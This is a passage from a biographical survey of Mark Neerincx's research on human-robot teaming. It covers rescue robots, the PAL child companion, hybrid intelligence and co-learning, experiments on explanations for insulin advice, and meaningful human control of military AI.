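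Neerincx also applied the idea of a robot partner to people with dementia. In the ReJAM project, a robot led group activities with music at a meeting centre. Thirty people with dementia and eight activity coordinators took part in three weekly sessions of 90 minutes. Neerincx reports that the sessions stimulated the participants socially, mentally, emotionally and physically, and that they particularly liked the activity built around memories. His summary includes no comparison with the same music without a robot, so it is unclear how much the robot added.

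### Teamwork with rescue robots

In NIFTi, Neerincx again studied how to keep someone's workload manageable when several things need their attention, as he had on naval ships. According to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Natural human-robot cooperation in dynamic environments*, the project ran from January 2010 to December 2013. DFKI coordinated it, and the other partners were TNO, Fraunhofer, the Swiss company BlueBotics, ETH Zurich, the Czech Technical University, Sapienza University of Rome, and fire services from Dortmund and Italy.

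Rescue robots were becoming more independent, but this did not make them good teammates. CORDIS's *Working together to assess real-life urban disaster sites* describes the aim as balancing what the robot needs for its own work with what the rescuer can handle. A robot that asks for help at every obstacle would overload the operator, but if it works silently, the operator may lose track of where it is and what it has found.

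The partners planned to start with an operator guiding the robot from a distance and, after two years, to have rescuers explore the site alongside it. A rescuer and a robot would agree on a route, then continually report what they saw and did. The partners also designed a new vehicle that could change its shape to cross rubble, with a drone to provide an additional view.

TNO's main task was to estimate the rescuer's cognitive task load and adapt the robot's behaviour to it. On a ship, software could derive the model's three factors largely from an operator's actions on a screen. A rescuer walking through a collapsed building generates less data of this kind, and task switches are especially hard to detect. The researchers therefore wanted to combine the mission plan with the rescuer's location, direction of movement and communication. If the estimate indicated overload or cognitive lock-up,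 the system could change the timing of its messages or shift tasks to the robot.

People who hand a task to a robot can lose track of the situation and find it hard to catch up. NIFTi addressed this with working agreements, in which rescuers decide before a mission when the robot may take over more of the work and when it may interrupt them. For example, a team might allow a robot to search a corridor alone but require it to report at once if it detects a person. During the mission, the display shows which mode the robot is in, and afterwards the team can revise the agreement.

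The running commentary was meant to preserve the rescuer's overview, but it also takes attention. In their risk list, the partners rated an increase in task load from the commentary as highly likely and serious, and they planned experiments to find a balance. They aimed to limit talk about misunderstandings between human and robot to 10 to 15 percent of total operation time. Firefighters from Dortmund and Italy were to evaluate the working agreements in the third and fourth years. These targets and plans date from before the project began, so they are not evidence that the approach worked.

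TRADR continued this research from November 2013 to December 2017, again under DFKI. The title of its CORDIS page, *Long-Term Human-Robot Teaming for Robot-Assisted Disaster Response*, indicates a focus on teamwork over a longer time. Unlike in a single search, people and robots then have to carry over what they have learned from one mission to the next. The project cost €11.1 million, of which the EU paid €8.7 million. Both of Neerincx's employers took part, with Delft receiving €746,478 in EU funding and TNO €617,600. The Commission's page lists organisations, not individual researchers, so it does not show what Neerincx himself did in TRADR.

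### Attachment and misplaced trust

People who treat a robot as a partner may also care about it too much or rely on it when they should not. In his lecture, Neerincx illustrates the first problem with Julie Carpenter's 2013 research on American soldiers who used robots to dispose of bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The soldiers gave the robots names and genders, grieved when one was damaged, and sometimes held a kind of funeral. They asked for repairs instead of a replacement so they could keep the same robot. On rare occasions, they put themselves in danger to protect one.

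This is a serious objection to rescue robots, because their main advantage is that they are expendable. Working agreements can reduce misplaced trust by helping rescuers judge what a robot is doing and when to step in. They help much less with affection, because a rescuer may understand a robot's limits and still go back for it.

The PAL team wanted children to bond with the robot, and expected those who liked it to work harder on their goals. At a diabetes camp, Sinoo and colleagues found that children bonded more strongly with the physical robot than with its avatar, though the difference was smaller for children who saw the two as the same character. Children who felt a stronger friendship were also more motivated to do the tasks. The designers responded by making the robot and the avatar more alike, so that the bond would carry over to the tablet at home.

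As a safeguard, PAL directed the friendship towards independence. The goals were things the child wanted to do without the robot, such as staying with relatives, and parents and hospital staff still helped choose them. The explanations and sharing rules were also meant to give children reasons to trust the robot beyond liking it. This is a sensible answer to the worry that a robot might replace human care, but it does not settle what happens when a child has to give the robot up. The trial measured knowledge, self-care and quality of life while children had access to PAL. To test the objection, researchers would have to follow the children after that access ended.

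## Hybrid intelligence, human control of AI and present roles, 2018 to 2026

PAL adapted to children mainly through models and rules that researchers had written beforehand. In recent years Neerincx has also studied machines that keep learning while people work with them, and how people can stay in control of such machines. He writes on his undated TNO profile that AI systems can increasingly act on their own, but that they process information and reach decisions in fundamentally different ways from people, which brings opportunities and risks. He therefore wants researchers to study people and AI together, as one group whose members keep adapting to each other. The AI would have to reason about its own reasoning and improve how it learns, so that it can fit the needs of particular people and teams.

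He had taken the same view in his work for ESA. If he is right, testing an AI system on its own before people use it gives only limited information, since both the system and its users will have changed after a few months.

### The hybrid intelligence agenda

Neerincx uses the term "hybrid intelligence" for what such a group would have. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a combination of human and machine intelligence that extends people's abilities instead of replacing them and achieves goals neither could reach alone. Neerincx is one of the paper's 26 authors, along with Jonker and Hindriks, which shows that he supported the agenda but not which ideas came from him.

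The agenda divides the problem into four challenges:

- **Collaborative.** An AI system has to work out what its human partners believe and want, and agree with them on who does what.
- **Adaptive.** It has to learn during use, because teams, tasks and preferences change.
- **Responsible.** Its designers have to build in legal and ethical limits and find ways to check that it respects them.
- **Explainable.** People and AI systems have to be able to explain their goals and strategies to each other.

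Akata and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation conflicts with safety, because a system that keeps learning can learn something harmful. They suggest limiting what it may learn and tracking its changes so that people can find out why it made a particular decision.

One of their examples, which resembles PAL, is a robot dog that accompanies a teenager with leukaemia through long hospital stays, answers simple questions about diet and the daily schedule, and passes medical questions to the right specialist. They also cite an experiment by Ligthart, Neerincx, Hindriks and others with 75 children aged 8 to 11, which compared ways for a robot and a child to get to know each other and found that some worked much better than others.

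In 2020 the group argued for hybrid intelligence partly on the grounds that machines surpassed people in many pattern recognition and optimisation tasks but fell short on general knowledge, common sense and collaboration. AI has since improved greatly in these areas, so this part of the argument is weaker. The group's other reason, that people do not want to be ruled by machines, does not depend on who is more skilled.

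The Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre works on the same four challenges. According to VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence*, the centre brings together researchers from VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Neerincx is clearly connected to it through Delft and the agenda, but it is uncertain whether he has a formal position at the centre.

### How people and machines learn together

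Neerincx worked on the adaptive challenge with Karel van den Bosch, a colleague at TNO. With two others, they wrote *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019). In co-learning, people and AI systems learn about the task and about each other while they work. They explain that an artificial partner needs a mental model of the task, its own role and the roles of others, and must be able to express and clarify that model. For example, a rescue robot that cannot lift a beam should know this, realise that the rescuer may expect it to try, and warn the rescuer in time.

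Emma van Zoelen examined how this learning happens in practice in her Delft doctorate, which she defended on 24 November 2025. Neerincx supervised it with David Abbink of Delft's mechanical engineering faculty. Van den Bosch was an external adviser, and TNO funded it. Her thesis, *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (van Zoelen, 2025), describes two alternating stages. First the partners adjust to each other, often without noticing. Then they communicate about what worked so that they can keep doing it.

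In one experiment, a person and a virtual robot had to free earthquake victims from rubble. The robot used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. Teams kept to one strategy for a while and then switched suddenly, often after a change in the task, rather than improving gradually. When the person adapted to the robot's strategy, the robot was more likely to learn to stick with it.

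Van Zoelen, Neerincx, Abbink and others then tried co-learning with a physical robot. Six people each learned to hand over an object together with a robot arm that had a soft artificial hand. Cameras tracked the person's gloved hand, and the person had a second task to do at the same time. The robot kept a score for each action it could take in each situation and updated the scores according to the rewards it received. The researchers had set five requirements for co-learning:

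- Both partners work towards the same goal and receive similar rewards for their joint result.
- They learn at the same time.
- They depend on each other.
- Both can adapt.
- Each can understand what the other is doing.

Three of the six pairs met all five. The study was qualitative, and van Zoelen and her co-authors presented it as a demonstration that co-learning can occur in a physical task. It is too small to show how often this would happen, or whether a robot that learns makes a better partner than one with fixed behaviour.

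Her last experiment dealt with the second stage. Participants could use an interface, the "Collaboration Book", to record a way of working they had noticed, which the AI partner could then carry out when it applied. Teams with the book improved more over time than teams without it, although the advantage disappeared in more complex situations. Participants with the book also rated the collaboration much more highly. But they used it to direct the machine, which largely ended the mutual adaptation the researchers wanted to support. One proposition van Zoelen attached to her thesis is that people like to control machines as tools, and that a true machine partner requires them to accept its superiority in some respects. Neerincx approved the propositions as defendable, which does not mean he agrees with them.

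Two related experiments used a simulated rescue mission. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, a person played the robot, and planned sequences of interaction helped participants understand their partner. *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, a follow-up by Van Zoelen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues without Neerincx, found that these sequences improved people's knowledge and their understanding of the robot, but not the team's performance.

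### Two experiments on explanations

A study of explainable AI, meaning methods that let a system give reasons for its output, also found that better understanding did not improve decisions. Jasper van der Waa, who worked at both TNO and Delft, carried it out with Neerincx and two others. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) explains that many researchers relied on intuition about what makes a good explanation and did not test it on users.

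They compared two kinds of explanation for advice on insulin doses. A rule-based explanation gives the threshold behind the advice, for example that the dose should be lower because the temperature is below 10 degrees, but would have been normal above 30 degrees. An example-based explanation gives two past cases, such as a day at 7 degrees when a lower dose was right and a day at 31 degrees when a normal dose was. A third group received advice without an explanation.

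Each experiment had 45 participants, about 15 per group, who did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients. In the first experiment, they saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then had to predict its advice in 30 new situations and identify which of three factors had decided it. The second experiment used a system that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants learned from feedback on 18 decisions that it could be wrong, then made 30 decisions with its help.

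| Measure | Rules, compared with no explanation | Examples, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the deciding factor | Better (p < .001) | No significant difference |
| Predicting advice in new situations | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Feeling of understanding the system | Stronger (p = .001) | No significant difference |
| Following the advice | More often (p = .049) | More often (p < .001) |
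| Making correct decisions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Both kinds of explanation made people more willing to follow the system's advice but did not significantly improve their decisions. If participants had followed only the right advice more often, their decisions would have improved by as much as their use of the advice increased, so they probably followed more of the wrong advice too. How well people thought they understood the system was also unrelated to their test results. Several participants said the explanations lacked a causal reason, which van der Waa and colleagues thought was why people could not apply them to new situations.

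In the hybrid intelligence agenda, Neerincx and his co-authors wrote that explanations consistently increase both trust and people's ability to judge whether a decision is accurate. In this study, however, explanations increased compliance without clearly improving judgement. The groups of 15 were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the system was fictitious. The result for predicting advice also contains an error, because the published test statistic would indicate a highly significant effect, while the p-value of .264 is not significant. The authors treat it as no effect.

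### Control of military AI

Neerincx worked with Jurriaan van Diggelen, van den Bosch and Marc Steen, all at TNO, on the question of who makes the decisions in military systems. Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough influence over a machine to be responsible for what it does. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) takes this to mean that people make all moral decisions. A moral decision is one that affects human values, including privacy, freedom and physical safety.

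People also need enough time and information to decide. If a self-driving car hands control to its driver a moment before a crash, the driver takes the blame without ever having had control. The authors base their approach on three principles:

- Control should guide every phase of a project, from analysis through design to evaluation.
- It depends on people, machines, their interaction and the context, and not on the technology alone.
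- It extends over time and involves several people, who make some decisions before a mission and others during it.

They use team design patterns to put these principles into practice. These patterns are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide and hand over work. Van Diggelen, Neerincx and two colleagues had written about such patterns in 2019, and van der Waa, Neerincx, Jonker and others applied them to moral decisions in 2020.

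In one pattern, a machine does routine work while a person watches for moral issues and takes over when one arises. A drone might survey an area at low altitude on its own. If civilians appear, a thorough inspection conflicts with their privacy, so the person decides whether the drone should stay low or climb. This fails if the person doesn't notice the civilians or isn't ready to take over. Alternatively, the person can decide before the flight that the drone must never fly low over civilians. That gives the person more time to think but less information about the situation, and the drone has to recognise civilians reliably. The authors accept that the patterns support control but do not guarantee it.

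They tried their approach on a search-and-rescue mission in a fictional country. After an explosion in a block of flats, one team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots, with abilities the researchers expected robots to have in about eight years. Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. A week later they discussed which values were at stake.

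Some soldiers wanted control but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions, because this would increase their workload. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They noted that a robot looking from a height of 70 centimetres can miss a victim whom a standing person would see. They expected trust to grow slowly and disappear quickly, and they wanted people to remain responsible.

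The case tested how soldiers reacted to a possible future team, and it produced new requirements, such as limiting communication and showing the robot's location. It only illustrates the wider method. The researchers had not yet chosen a team design pattern, so the soldiers did not compare patterns, and nobody measured whether the design led to better moral decisions. Van den Bosch, van Diggelen, van der Waa and two others, but not Neerincx, later studied the effects of team design on human control in AI-assisted pandemic triage, in a paper cited in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025).

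### Responsibility in a team with AI

Calling an AI system a teammate can make it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, because people share credit and blame with colleagues but a machine cannot be held responsible for its mistakes. Some of TNO's language is open to this objection. In a paper that Neerincx did not co-write, van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) described human-agent teaming as interaction in which people and machines behave as "equal team partners".

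Researchers elsewhere have also questioned the choice between "tool" and "teammate". *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a November 2026 news item from RC Trust, summarises a paper by ten researchers who separate what a system does, how people experience it and what responsibilities it should have. An assistant may do a colleague's work and even feel like one without being able to take on the same ethical or legal responsibilities.

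The best reply from Neerincx's group is the division of work in the 2023 chapter, where people and machines can cooperate closely but are not equals, because only people may make moral decisions. This is a good answer to who should be responsible, but it does not ensure that the person responsible will judge independently. In the insulin experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow a system they knew could be wrong. An officer who approves an AI recommendation for similar reasons would be formally responsible for a decision largely shaped by the machine.

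Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the line between making a moral decision and carrying one out is also unclear. A torpedo that hits the target a person chose is carrying out a decision, but an unmanned ship that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has some freedom to interpret its orders. Experts have to judge how much of that freedom is acceptable.

Co-learning makes this harder. According to the chapter, people should become better at predicting a machine as they get used to it, which would improve control. But the chapter also describes highly adaptive systems as less predictable and harder to control, and Neerincx wants AI to keep adapting throughout its use. In van Zoelen's last experiment, people gained control by giving the machine instructions, but mutual adaptation suffered. Designers may therefore have to choose which parts of a machine's behaviour can change.

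### Views on weapons, regulation and catastrophic risk

The 2023 chapter also contains Neerincx's clearest statement on autonomous weapons. He and his co-authors oppose a general ban on weapons without meaningful human control. They argue that inspectors can detect a banned chemical, but control depends on how and where people use a system. They add that a ban could expose soldiers to dangers that a robot could have faced instead.

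They would instead restrict autonomy to certain contexts, for example by allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but not in cities. They point to Goalkeeper, a naval gun that fires on its own only at fast incoming missiles in open waters. Systems that are both very harmful and too unpredictable might not be acceptable in any context, which would amount to a full ban on them. Their proposal is more precise than a general ban, but outside inspectors would still have to find out where and how an army uses its robots.

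The chapter leaves out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence because it is unclear whether, when and in what form such systems will appear, though its authors expect that they would create unprecedented problems of control. The hybrid intelligence agenda warns of "potentially catastrophic consequences" when people overestimate a system and use it for tasks it cannot do.

These are joint statements. A limited search found no statement by Neerincx alone on AI regulation, autonomous weapons or catastrophic risk, but he may have expressed personal views elsewhere.

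### Posts and recent work

Neerincx still held both his Delft chair and his TNO post in 2026, according to the programme of VALE 2026, a workshop in Bremen. An undated TU Delft course biography calls him a senior research scientist at TNO, which appears to be an earlier title.

The research topics in his workshop biography continue his work on ePartners and human control. They include software that talks with a person over a long period and builds a memory of what they value, dividing moral decisions between people and machines, and how mutual dependence affects trust. Firefighting is one of the applications.

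The dated records of his recent output are less complete. The TU Delft research portal lists datasets that he created with N. Albers, Brinkman and others between 2023 and January 2025, and van Zoelen's doctorate shows that he was still supervising research in November 2025. An older, undated version of the portal lists 327 research outputs, 26 datasets and 19 supervised works.
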